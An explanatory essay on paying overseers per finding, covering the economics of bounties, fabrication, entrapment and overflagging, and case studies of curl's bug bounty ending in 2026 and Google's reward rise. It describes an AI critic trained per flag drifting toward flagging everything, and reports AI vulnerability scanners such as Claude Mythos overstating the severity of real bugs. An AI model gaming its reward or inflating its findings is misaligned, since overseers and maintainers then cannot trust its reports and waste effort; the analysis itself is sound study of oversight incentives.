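# Paying overseers per detected failure: fabrication, entrapment and overflagging

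## Why overseers are paid per finding, and what can go wrong

Overseers are paid per finding when they earn more by reporting more failures. A software company does this when it pays outsiders for each security flaw they report (a bug bounty), and so does a public health insurer that lets auditors keep a share of the money recovered from billing errors they uncover. Police forces have paid informants this way. AI developers do it when they pay people to make a model misbehave, or when they train one AI system to find faults in another and reward it for each fault. Searching for failures is slow work that someone on a fixed wage can neglect, and paying per finding gives them a reason to do it. But someone who profits from failures may also report trivial ones, cause new ones or make them up.

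Paying an overseer per finding involves three parties. The target is the person, program or AI model being checked. The overseer looks for failures in what the target does. The principal pays or trains the overseer and relies on its reports, usually because the principal lacks the time or skill to check the target itself. A finding is the overseer's claim that a failure occurred, and the claim may be false.

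*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives the example of a factory. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner can see only that the pieces have arrived. A production engineer draws a sample of fixed size, counts the faulty pieces and reports a number to the owner. The worker is the target, the engineer is the overseer and the owner is the principal. A similar arrangement arises in AI when a company has one language model write code and a second model check it for bugs. During training, the second model receives a numerical reward, and behavior that earns a high reward becomes more frequent. If the reward rises with the number of bugs it flags, the second model is in the position of an engineer whom the owner pays for each faulty piece reported.

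### Flat pay and the case for rewards

A fixed wage gives the overseer no reason to lie. Tirole's engineer earns the same whatever number goes into the report, so the owner can get truthful reports by paying only the engineer's salary. This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the engineer draws the sample at all. Tirole takes the overseer's effort as given; without that assumption, an engineer who makes up the number earns as much as one who spends the morning measuring. The second is that no money or favours pass secretly between engineer and worker. If they do, the two can agree to under-report faults and split what the worker gains. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner observes nothing except delivery, the engineer's reports then become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

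Rewards for detection address both weaknesses. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed an extreme version of the idea, in which private individuals and firms would investigate offences, catch offenders and prosecute them. An enforcer who won the case would keep the entire fine, and one who lost would pay the defendant's legal expenses. An idle enforcer would earn nothing. Bribery would also be pointless, because an enforcer who could collect the whole fine would not accept less to keep quiet, and no offender would offer more.

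Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that the proposal was less unusual than it looked. Bounties on dangerous animals, paid police informers and antitrust class actions shared its main features, and England had relied on bounties to enforce much of its criminal law for centuries before giving them up during the 1800s. Landes and Posner tried to explain why societies had moved away from the system, and part of their explanation has nothing to do with dishonesty. A government can save on policing by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. If an offence does $100 of harm and the police catch one offender in ten, a fine of $1,000 makes the expected cost of offending equal to the harm. But a private enforcer earns $1,000 per conviction, so competing enforcers will spend up to $1,000 to catch somebody who did $100 of damage. They will therefore spend more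 on searching than is good for society, even if everything they find is true.

*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) adds two drawbacks that can arise even when enforcers act in good faith. Enforcers who compete for the same offenders put in too much effort overall because each ignores that catching an offender leaves fewer for the others, as fishing crews do on a shared lake. And enforcers whose income depends on how many offenders they catch will skimp on work that helps everyone, such as passing on information or assisting with a colleague's investigation.

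### Fabrication, provocation, inflation and overflagging

Animal bounties also provide clear examples of how a reward for findings can go wrong. Landes and Posner recall cases that a US Department of Agriculture yearbook described in the 1890s, in which people handed in a dog's ear to claim the bounty for a coyote. Other people raised coyotes to turn them in.

Handing in the dog's ear is fabrication. The overseer reports a failure that it knows, or has every reason to believe, never happened. A software equivalent is reporting a security hole in a function that the program does not contain. Raising coyotes is provocation, where the failure is real but would not have happened without the overseer. A police officer who talks a reluctant person into a drug sale and then arrests them has provoked a crime, and courts handle such cases under the law of entrapment. Provocation is much harder to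 catch than fabrication when checking claims, because a bred coyote's ears are real coyote ears.

Inflation means reporting a real but minor fault as a serious one. The factory engineer might record a scratch as a crack, and a tester might present a chatbot's clumsy answer about household chemicals as evidence that it will help a poisoner. Overflagging means reporting so readily that many of the findings are false. An overseer can do this without being dishonest. An auditor who queries every invoice that looks slightly odd may believe each query is justified, and an AI critic trained with rewards for catching bugs may flag every line that resembles a bug.

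Landes and Posner's list of ways to enlarge the "catch" overlaps with these. Inventing an offence and prosecuting an innocent person for someone else's offence are both fabrication, and encouraging a crime is provocation. An enforcer who knows that someone is about to commit a crime can also wait until it is complete, because a completed crime carries a heavier fine than an attempt. This falls between provocation and inflation, since the enforcer lets the failure grow without causing it or lying about its size. A security researcher does the same by leaving a small weakness unreported until it becomes a large one.

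### When a report pays

Simple arithmetic shows how strongly a payment scheme pulls towards bad reports. Let B be the bounty for an accepted report, F the penalty for a rejected one, and c the cost of preparing and filing a report. If the overseer puts the chance of acceptance at p, the report earns B with probability p, loses F with probability 1 − p, and costs c either way. It pays to file when

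pB − (1 − p)F − c ≥ 0,

and rearranging gives

p ≥ (F + c) / (B + F).

With a bounty of $1,000 the threshold moves as follows.

| Filing cost c | Penalty F | Lowest chance worth filing | Reports per acceptance at that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 2% | 50 |
| $1 | $0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| $20 | $100 | about 11% | about 9 |
| $20 | $960 | 50% | 2 |

In the top row, an overseer who cares only about money files anything with at least a one-in-fifty chance of being a real flaw. The principal then has to triage the reports, sorting true from false. If each report takes an hour to check, the principal spends fifty hours on reports of that quality for every real flaw, at no expense to the overseer. If the filing cost fell to $1, the figure would be a thousand hours. AI writing tools have cut filing costs in this way, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for moving data across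 networks, ended their bug bounty in 2026 because they were receiving too many invalid reports.

A penalty of $100, a tenth of the bounty, raises the threshold for reporting more than fivefold. But penalties also deter honest people with uncertain evidence. With a penalty of F = $960, an overseer who sees a 30% chance of a catastrophic flaw keeps quiet, although the principal would surely have wanted to hear about it. A lost reputation, a suspended account or a place in a slower queue can replace a cash penalty, provided the overseer has something to lose, which isn't the case for someone who can open a new account under another name.

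The rule depends on the chance that the principal accepts a report, which can differ from the chance that the report is true. If checking were perfect, the two would be equal and fabrication would never pay. But checkers sometimes accept wholly invented reports. With no penalty and a filing cost of $1, fabrication breaks even if the checker accepts one invented report in a thousand. With a $20 cost and a $100 penalty, the checker would have to accept about one in nine.

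A similar calculation applies to inflating the severity of findings. Suppose a programme pays $100 for a minor flaw and $1,000 for a serious one, and downgrades exaggerated reports. An overseer then loses nothing by calling every minor flaw serious, because a downgraded report still earns $100. If the programme instead pays nothing for reports it catches exaggerating, the overseer risks a certain $100, and exaggerating earns more on average only if it succeeds more than 10% of the time.

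For an AI overseer in training, c is close to zero, so the threshold shrinks to F/(B + F). If a confirmed flag earns one point and a rejected flag earns nothing, the threshold is zero and the best policy is to flag everything. Subtracting a point for each rejected flag raises the threshold to one half. The model does not have to work this out, because training reinforces whatever scored well. Over many rounds, this pushes behaviour towards the threshold, though how far depends on the details of the training.

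### Why rare failures make for false findings

Even an honest and fairly accurate overseer will report mostly false findings when failures are rare. Three rates describe an overseer's accuracy. Recall is the share of real failures that it finds. The false alarm rate is the share of faultless items that it flags anyway. Precision is the share of its findings that are true. Precision depends on the other two and also on the base rate, meaning how common failures are among the items it checks:

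precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate).

If a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate reads 10,000 actions by another AI system, and 1% of those actions are bad, it catches 90 of the 100 bad actions and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of its 585 findings, 90 are true, so its precision is about 15%. If only 0.1% of the actions are bad, the same monitor catches 9 of the 10 bad actions and wrongly flags about 500 harmless ones, so its precision is a little under 2%. Raising precision to 50% at this lower base rate, with recall still at 90%, would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.09%.

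An overseer may have a low confirmation rate (the share of submitted reports that the recipient accepts as real) without cheating, if its target rarely fails. This makes confirmation rates a risky basis for penalties, because an overseer assigned to a careful target will look worse than an equally good one assigned to a sloppy target.

Pay per finding aggravates the problem, because most overseers can choose how suspicious to be. Suppose the monitor's operator can loosen its settings so that recall rises from 90% to 95% and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%. At the 0.1% base rate, the looser setting yields on average half an extra true finding per 10,000 actions and about 500 extra false ones. An operator who earns $1,000 for each confirmed finding and pays nothing for rejected ones earns an extra $500 on average, so the change is profitable if a flag costs less than $1 to file. The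 principal gets about 500 more flags to read and will probably start to skim them.

### What a larger bonus does to the target

So far the number of failures has been fixed, but it often varies because targets behave better when they expect someone to look. Game theorists model this as the inspection game. The target decides whether to break a rule and the overseer decides whether to inspect, neither knowing the other's choice. An inspection costs the overseer k, and the overseer earns a bonus b for each violation an inspection uncovers. The target gains g by breaking the rule and loses L if caught.

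No predictable pattern can last in this game. If the overseer always inspected, and L were larger than g, the target would comply, and the inspections would be wasted money. If the overseer then stopped, the target would go back to violating, and inspection would pay again. The only stable outcome is a mixture in which each side is indifferent between its options. The overseer is indifferent when the expected bonus just covers the cost, so the violation rate v satisfies v × b = k, or

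v = k / b.

In the same way, the target is indifferent when the inspection rate equals g/L.

Oddly, the violation rate in these formulas depends on the overseer's costs and bonus, while the inspection rate depends only on what the target stands to gain and lose. Suppose an inspection costs $10, the bonus is $200, a violation is worth $50 to the target, and getting caught costs the target $500. Violations settle at 5% and inspections at 10%. Out of 10,000 cases, the overseer inspects 1,000 and finds 50 violations, earning $10,000 in bonuses, which equals its inspection costs. If the principal raises the bonus to $1,000, the violation rate falls to 1%. The overseer still inspects 1,000 cases but finds only 10 violations, so it again earns $10,000 in bonuses.

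The larger bonus has cut violations by four fifths. But honest work still only covers its costs, and honest findings have become scarce, while a false finding pays five times as much as before. An overseer who was never tempted to invent a violation for $200 may be tempted at $1,000, especially after a long run of inspections without a finding.

In Landes and Posner's model, the fine both deters offenders and pays the enforcers. Raising it always increases the chance of catching any given offender, but the number of convictions may rise or fall because there are fewer offenders left to convict. They also find that a monopolist enforcer, unlike competing enforcers, takes into account that vigorous enforcement reduces the number of offences, and so holds back. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models a monopolist whose earnings depend on the number of detections. It strengthens Polinsky's 1980 argument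 that a principal may be unable to get intensive monitoring this way, because the enforcer foresees the loss of revenue. An overseer can therefore keep its income up without making false reports, by leaving some failures in place.

How much of this applies depends on whether the target responds to incentives. Coyotes do not change their behavior when the bounty goes up, and Landes and Posner note that animal bounties would be a perfect analogy for law enforcement only if nothing could deter offenders. Most software bugs don't respond to incentives either. Nobody chose to write them, and finding them reduces their number only because someone then fixes them. A person who pads invoices can respond to incentives, and so is much closer to the target in the inspection game.

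### Hard evidence, soft evidence and framing

Whether a large reward is safe depends above all on what evidence the overseer must provide to earn it. Economists call evidence hard if an overseer can hide it but cannot forge it, and soft if the overseer can report anything, whatever really happened (Angelucci and Russo, 2012, *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*). In practice, hard evidence is difficult or impossible to fake, and others can check it. For example, a working reproduction of a software bug is hard evidence because anyone can run it, while an opinion that some code "looks unsafe" is soft.

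The distinction explains why early researchers on rewards worried so little about false accusation. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) describes Tirole's 1986 model as one in which the overseer either finds hard evidence or finds nothing conclusive. A police officer, for example, can overlook a drunk driver's blood sample but cannot fabricate a tainted one. Under that assumption, the only corruption to worry about is the bribe for looking away, and a reward for reporting solves that problem. The paper contrasts this with an officer who catches drivers running red lights, where the only evidence is the officer's word. A reward for each driver reported then makes the officer less willing to take a bribe from a guilty driver, but it also makes accusing an innocent one profitable.

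Polinsky and Shavell put figures on that second temptation, which they call framing. An enforcer who frames an innocent person collects a reward r, unless the authorities discover the frame-up. They do so with probability q, and then take back the reward and impose a fine f. Framing pays when (1 − q)r exceeds qf, that is, when

r > qf / (1 − q).

This is the reporting rule again, with a filing cost of zero and 1 − q as the chance of acceptance. In their main numerical example, the authorities uncover 6% of frame-ups and fine the enforcer responsible $10,000, which is everything the enforcer owns. The largest reward that still deters framing is $638. Deterring bribery would take a reward of $8,000, because a guilty person facing a $10,000 fine can offer a large bribe to avoid it, so no single reward deters both. An $8,000 reward would deter framing only if the authorities exposed 44% of frame-ups,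 and exposing them costs money. The best policy in the example is to pay $638 and tolerate bribery. With other numbers, in which innocent people are seldom in a position to be framed and bribes are small, the best reward is $9,600. That reward stops bribery, but enforcers extort money from innocent people by threatening to frame them.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that, in their model, the state should not severely punish enforcers who extort innocent people by threatening to frame them. An enforcer who can no longer sell silence will carry out the threat and collect the reward. They grant that this result may fail if framing takes effort or if victims cannot tell which threats are serious. Their other suggestion is more likely to hold up: give enforcers more to lose, for instance by paying them well above what they could earn elsewhere. Dismissal then becomes a stronger deterrent, so the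 principal can more safely offer a larger reward.

False findings harm whoever is blamed, and they also weaken deterrence, which depends on the difference between the penalties that guilty and innocent people expect. If an offender expects to pay $1,000 and an innocent person expects to pay $200 because they might be framed, committing the offence adds only $800 to the expected penalty. Likewise, the more often training penalises an AI model for faults it did not commit, the less the model gains by avoiding faults.

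Khalil and colleagues build on this asymmetry. In their model an overseer acting alone can still only suppress evidence, but overseer and target together can forge it, as when a driver helps an officer swap blood samples. To discourage such forgeries, the principal must pay the overseer for admitting that the evidence was inconclusive. But the overseer can then threaten to bury proof that the target did good work and collect the payment for having found nothing. They conclude that the principal should always prevent extortion but may do better to tolerate some bribery, because extortion takes money from people who can show that they behaved well, while bribes come from people who cannot. They also suggest testing whether police corruption fell after patrol cars got video cameras, which let others check an officer's account.

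Landes and Posner were less worried about framing than this later work. They argued that in a contested case, money spent on proving the truth usually goes further than money spent on proving a falsehood, so framing would normally be a poor investment. They also saw no good reason to think that private enforcers would commit such abuses more often than public ones, who commit them too. The argument about money has some merit, but it requires that somebody contest the finding with enough money to do it properly, and that the framer have to spend heavily to stand a chance. Landes and Posner concede in a note that it can fail when the defendant is poor, and propose that the state provide counsel. A volunteer who maintains free software and receives forty machine-written vulnerability reports in a week is in the opposite situation, because the accusations take almost no effort to make and answering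 them takes up the volunteer's evenings.

When evidence is unavoidably soft, the principal can still link the overseer's pay to something the overseer does not control. Angelucci and Russo study an overseer who can report anything. If the overseer arrives after the work is done, its reports are useless to the principal. If it arrives beforehand and its pay rises with a publicly visible measure of the project's success, such as profit, it has a reason to promise the worker fair treatment and keep that promise, because a worker who expects false accusations will not make an effort. A one-off audit of finished work lacks both things this remedy needs, which are an outcome everyone can see and an overseer who can commit itself in advance.

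Hard evidence protects against fabrication, but much less against the other abuses. Reproducing a bug proves that it exists, but not how serious it is or how it got there. Landes and Posner mention an old fraud that would pass any test of authenticity, in which the enforcer pays an accomplice to commit a crime, secures the conviction and shares the bounty with the accomplice. A programmer who plants a bug for a friend to report is running the same scheme, and the bug will be reproducible. The scheme works only if the reward exceeds the accomplice's penalty, which may be close to nothing for a programmer whose planted bug looks like an ordinary mistake.

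## The curl bug bounty and its end in 2026

curl is a free program that transfers data to and from web addresses, and its companion library, libcurl, lets other software do the same. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, puts the number of installations at around thirty billion. A small team looks after the roughly 180,000 lines of code, some of them in their spare time. A serious flaw could expose a great many machines, and the few people who would have to fix it are the same people who read every false alarm.

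### How the bounty worked

In April 2019 the curl project began paying outsiders for security reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes and their private inboxes. The project offered up to $2,000 per problem (Stenberg, 2019, *the curl hackerone bug bounty*). The maximum later rose to $10,000 for a critical flaw, with $500 for a minor one. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* gives typical awards of about $500 for low severity, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high.

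Reporters filed claims privately, and curl's security team investigated each one before accepting or rejecting it. If the team accepted a claim, the flaw received a severity level, which largely determined the award, and a CVE, an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

A sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the awards and also gave curl 20% of each one. Nobody paid the team for time spent on reports it rejected. In principle the 20% gave curl a small reason to accept doubtful reports, but at the time of Stenberg's count the team had received 477 reports, about six a month, and confirmed only 73 of them, about 15%. The sponsor had paid $84,260, or roughly $177 per report filed.

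By the time it closed, the programme had uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) called it quite successful and credited it with making curl better. For most of the programme's life, the team read six or seven reports for each real flaw and evidently found that acceptable.

### Why Stenberg stopped paying

During 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, and the share that the team could confirm as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI and bug reporting, gives the same figure. Stenberg said at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels, that about one report in six had once been real, but that the rate had fallen to one in 20 or 30 (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

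Even at odds of one in 30, and with only the $500 award for a minor flaw, a report earned about $17 on average. That is poor pay for a day spent reading code, but it was enough to make filing worthwhile for someone who could prompt an AI system to write a report in a few minutes.

Some of the reports were fabricated. One from May 2025 described a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that web browsers use. It included a proof of concept and a transcript from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program does as it runs. A pasted transcript is weak evidence, and this one was fake. The report also attributed the flaw to a function that curl does not contain. Stenberg admitted that he had wasted far too much time on it.

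Other reporters were probably sincere. Stenberg thought that many people believe an AI chatbot will find a security problem if they ask for one, and then feel they had better report it. This overflagging takes the team as much time as deliberately false reports do. He also blamed the $10,000 top award for exaggerated severity ratings, because people dreamed of winning it and so "every report is labeled critical".

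Stenberg tried milder measures before giving up on the bounty. He used a new submission form to ask reporters whether they had used AI. Three or four people said they had, and then everyone stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked better, though not well enough. When another maintainer asked him for advice, Stenberg replied that every way of limiting bad reports also makes it harder to submit good ones.

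The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. In his announcement, Stenberg called this an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". The project complained more bluntly of "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for his use of AI tools, supported the decision in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. Stenberg told the same outlet only that he hoped it would remove some of the incentive.

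### What happened after the money stopped

At the same time, the project moved its security inbox from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that closing the bounty might not make much difference. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 reported fewer submissions, but AI-written junk had already reached the new inbox. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the flood had "dried out substantially" by 25 February, but wondered whether people hadn't worked out where to send their reports.

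The same post announced that curl would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without paying bounties. GitHub's system had no way to publish rejected reports or label junk ones for later counting, and no direct way to block an abusive user from within a report. A project that can no longer withhold money depends more on such tools.

Reports later picked up again, and they were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that submissions were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them involved AI, and the team was confirming 15 to 16% as vulnerabilities. Many of the others described real bugs that were not security problems.

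| Period | Reward | Inbox | Volume | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | HackerOne | Less than half the 2025 rate | About 15% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | More than twice earlier years | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Sharply down | At least one report |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | About twice 2025 | 15 to 16% |

The team's workload grew even though the percentage of reports that were real had recovered. Suppose curl received 100 reports over some stretch of 2025, five of them real vulnerabilities. Over the same stretch of spring 2026 it would have received about 200, of which about 31 were real. That is about six times as many vulnerabilities, but also nearly 80% more reports to reject (169, up from 95). By May, more than one report was arriving every day. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, described spending almost all his working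 days on the queue, and wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time.

The maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, which Stenberg later called possibly their best decision in a long while. Reports stayed fairly infrequent in the first half of August. Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 14 August 2026 also recorded one more piece of AI junk and said its sender was banned. Reports then increased again, and by October Stenberg described an avalanche with no end in sight.

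In response, the team has since 26 October asked people to use curl's public issue tracker to report flaws of low or medium severity. Only reports of high and critical flaws stay private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg conceded that the change would not reduce the work each report takes and would give attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but he hoped outsiders would do some of the checking. Anyone can now argue publicly for a higher or lower severity rating, and the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing.

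### Did ending the bounty improve the reports?

The February fall in reports to curl looks more like an effect of its move from HackerOne to GitHub than of the end of payments. Curl made both changes at the start of the month. Reports then rose to a record when it moved back to HackerOne without restoring the pay, but they should have stayed low if money had been holding the volume up. This makes it harder to credit the end of payments for the near disappearance of junk reports within about two months, even though the reporting rule implies that people who file only for cash will stop when the cash does.

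The quality of reports may have improved because ending the bounty drove off people who sent junk, because better AI tools brought in people with real findings, or both. Curl's figures alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

Other projects provide limited evidence about the cause. Stenberg asked on social media whether other maintainers were seeing the same shift, and people from more than two dozen projects said yes, including Firefox, Django, Python, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. He admitted the poll was unscientific. But these projects had not all abolished a bounty in January, so something else must have improved their reports.

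Liu and colleagues provide firmer evidence from 120,918 bug reports filed with 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. AI models classified the reports, and human reviewers checked the labels. The sample covered public bug reports of every kind, not bounty claims. Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share rose by 4.89 percentage points per quarter. So AI-assisted reporting was improving even where no reward had just been withdrawn.

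curl's rate rose by ten points or more between the 2025 figure and April, which is faster than that average. This leaves some room for the end of the bounty to have helped. The comparison is loose, though, because a report can count as valid in the study by describing any real bug, while curl's figure covers only vulnerabilities.

A bounty seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a surge in bad reports. A maintainer in Stenberg's FOSDEM audience said their project had never offered a bounty but had still seen a 600% increase in such reports. Ruby, Node and Rails did pay for reports and had seen no comparable surge when curl ended its bounty.

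Better evidence probably explains more of the recovery than the end of payment does. In the study by Liu and colleagues, reports where AI had helped to reproduce the bug had 2.25 times the odds of being valid, while using AI to write the report made no difference. Stenberg, who receives such reports, also noticed that building a working demonstration used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's job, but by late 2026 it took "a prompt or two". That helps honest reporters most, because they can now easily prove what they have found, and a maintainer can reasonably expect them to.

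AI-written demonstrations still need checking, since maintainers in the study rejected 23.53% of them, against 5.14% of others. Liu and colleagues also tested their own guidelines, which were to make each bug reproducible, verify the AI's claims and have a human take responsibility for the report. They submitted 53 AI-discovered bugs, of which maintainers had accepted 37 and rejected two, while the other 14 were still undecided. In the main dataset, only about a quarter of reports were judged valid. Academics testing their own guidelines are more careful than the average bounty hunter, so the gap overstates the effect of the guidelines alone.

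It is clearer that curl lost little by ending the payments. The bounty had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities in nearly seven years. In May 2026, halfway through a single release cycle, the team had already confirmed twelve, a record for the project, and the October release fixed 22. AI had made searching for vulnerabilities so easy that people did it for reasons other than money. A little-known program might not attract as much unpaid attention.

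### Exaggerated severity without a bounty

After curl ended the bounty, reporters could still get public credit if their finding became a CVE, and some people want that badly. In February 2026 someone appealed to MITRE, an organisation that helps run the CVE system, because curl had fixed their bug but refused to classify it as a vulnerability. The bug mattered only if a user contacted a web address that began with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before siding with curl in June. The original report dated from when curl still paid, so money may have been part of the motive at first, but no bounty was available by the time of the appeal.

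Stenberg wrote in October that it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. If reporters were only making honest mistakes about severity, they should sometimes understate it. However, his experience includes the bounty years, so it cannot show by itself that the bias persisted without a bounty. Results from AI scanners that earned no bounty are more informative.

One such scanner was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. Someone with access ran it on curl's code and sent the team the resulting report in May. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, writes that the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, the team concluded that only one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour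 that curl's documentation already described, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and the team found barely any false positives among them, so the model was good at finding faults but much less good at judging which were dangerous.

A larger batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities arrived in November from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for checking important open-source projects. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five. Another 36 were bugs but not vulnerabilities, three were not bugs, and one was wrong. The confirmation rate was 11%, lower than in the spring. But Stenberg had said in October that he meant to turn down more borderline cases, so some of the 36 might have been accepted as minor vulnerabilities six months earlier.

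Anthropic (2026) reports a much higher rate. By 2 November it had counted 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities across many projects, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and upheld 94.2%. The gap between 94% and 11% comes largely from what each side counts. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a true positive as a finding that a firm confirms as real, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Some of those are not what a project regards as a security risk. If curl had counted every real bug, its rate would have been 41 out of 45, or 91%. The scanner therefore invented few of its findings, but it rated many real bugs as more serious than they were.

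The 94.2% may also be too high for the findings the firms did not review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) pointed out, when the reviewed group was smaller, that the firms were unlikely to have received a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, and by November it had sent maintainers 3,225 findings without any outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

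Mythos was less accurate in rating the severity of vulnerabilities than in identifying real ones. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 vulnerabilities that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical, so nearly a third of the real ones were less serious than Mythos had rated them.

Help Net Security compared the model's severity ratings with those of maintainers and independent scorers for 27 findings that had received a CVE. The model had overstated the severity of 13 and understated one. Only one of its eight critical ratings was upheld. Another of the eight was for a flaw that an attacker could exploit only with a privileged internal credential, and the maintainers rated it low. A model reading source code cannot easily tell who will hold such a credential once the software is in use.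 That would explain many of the errors, but not why 13 of the 14 overstated the severity.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a wider gap in Anthropic's public ledger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Maintainers have a stake in the ratings too, because every serious flaw means urgent work for them, and Stenberg openly resists issuing CVEs for problems he thinks will never hurt anyone. But the outside firms Anthropic engaged also lowered the severity ratings of many findings, so maintainers' reluctance cannot explain the whole gap.

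None of this involved a bounty, so a cash reward cannot be the only cause of inflation. Anthropic still stood to gain from impressive results, and Stenberg dismissed the excitement around Mythos as "primarily marketing". Garrity instead suspects that the model assigned severity by a generic method, without instructions from someone who knew the subject.

Ignoring such a scanner would have been a serious mistake. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in how curl uploads data over HTTP/2, the predecessor of HTTP/3. In rare conditions, a malicious server could have run its own code on the user's machine. The report included a complete setup for reproducing the problem, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. The team rated the flaw's severity high, the first such rating since October 2023, and cut two weeks from the release schedule to get the fix out.

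## Google's vulnerability rewards and the rules against false reports

Google pays outsiders to report security flaws on a far larger scale than curl did. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* puts Google's payouts for 2025 at a record $17.1 million. The company runs separate programmes for products including Android, Chrome, open-source software and AI, each with its own reward schedule, and its security engineers triage the reports. In 2024 it raised rewards in one programme but not in others, which gave researchers a rare chance to study the effect of larger rewards.

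### The 2024 rise in rewards

Google raised rewards in its main programme in July 2024, after hardly changing them since 2013. The maximum for a flaw in Tier 0, the systems where a break-in would have global impact, went from $31,337 to $101,010. The maximum for Tier 3, the lowest-priority products, did not change. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, used the company's private records to study how bug hunters responded.

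The study counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people reported between January 2023 and December 2024. The comparison group was 367 vulnerabilities from two Google programmes whose reward amounts had stayed much the same since 2022, one covering abuse of Google's services and the other its open-source software. The data stop at the end of 2024 because AI tools and reward increases at other companies would have made later figures harder to interpret.

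The simplest test compares monthly averages before and after the rise. But the programme might have been growing anyway, so Wang and colleagues also fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. This method is called regression discontinuity, and the jump can be attributed to the reward only if nothing else changed at the same time. They also calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means that the number of bugs doubles when the average reward doubles.

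| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 | 48.33 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 | 15.33 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 1.50 | 4.67 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The total number of bugs rose by 37% while the average payment per bug nearly tripled, from $1,507 to $4,175. This modest response is uncertain. The estimated jump in July 2024 was about ten bugs a month, with an interval from a fall of eight to a rise of 28. In October 2024, Google launched a separate programme for its cloud products, which brought new publicity. When Wang and colleagues removed all cloud bugs from the data, the overall rise disappeared.

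The rise in the most valuable bugs remained after that check. Reports that Google's reviewers labelled "high merit", meaning of exceptional quality, more than tripled. Tier 0 bugs went from roughly one every three months to more than three a month. Their jump at July 2024 was statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues call it the closest thing they have to causal evidence. The comparison programmes showed no significant change in any type of bug. But the numbers are small, which makes the Tier 0 interval very wide. The high-merit interval extends well below 1, so those reports may have risen proportionally less than the pay.

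Existing hunters seem to have redirected their effort. The share of bugs in Tier 2, the ordinary Google products, fell by about half, and people who had reported before the rise found many of the extra Tier 0 bugs. Newcomers contributed too. No more of them arrived each month than before, but a small group were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that professionals choose targets by the reward offered, but that people who happen on a flaw while using a Google product will report it for any reasonable sum.

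### Whether false reports rose too

A principal would also want to know how many bad reports the money attracted. These data cannot show that, because they contain only findings that Google had accepted as vulnerabilities, with duplicates removed. The table would be the same even if rejected reports had doubled after July 2024, and most reports are not accepted. On an undated page for bug hunters, Google writes that approximately 90% of submissions through its reporting form have little or no practical significance for security.

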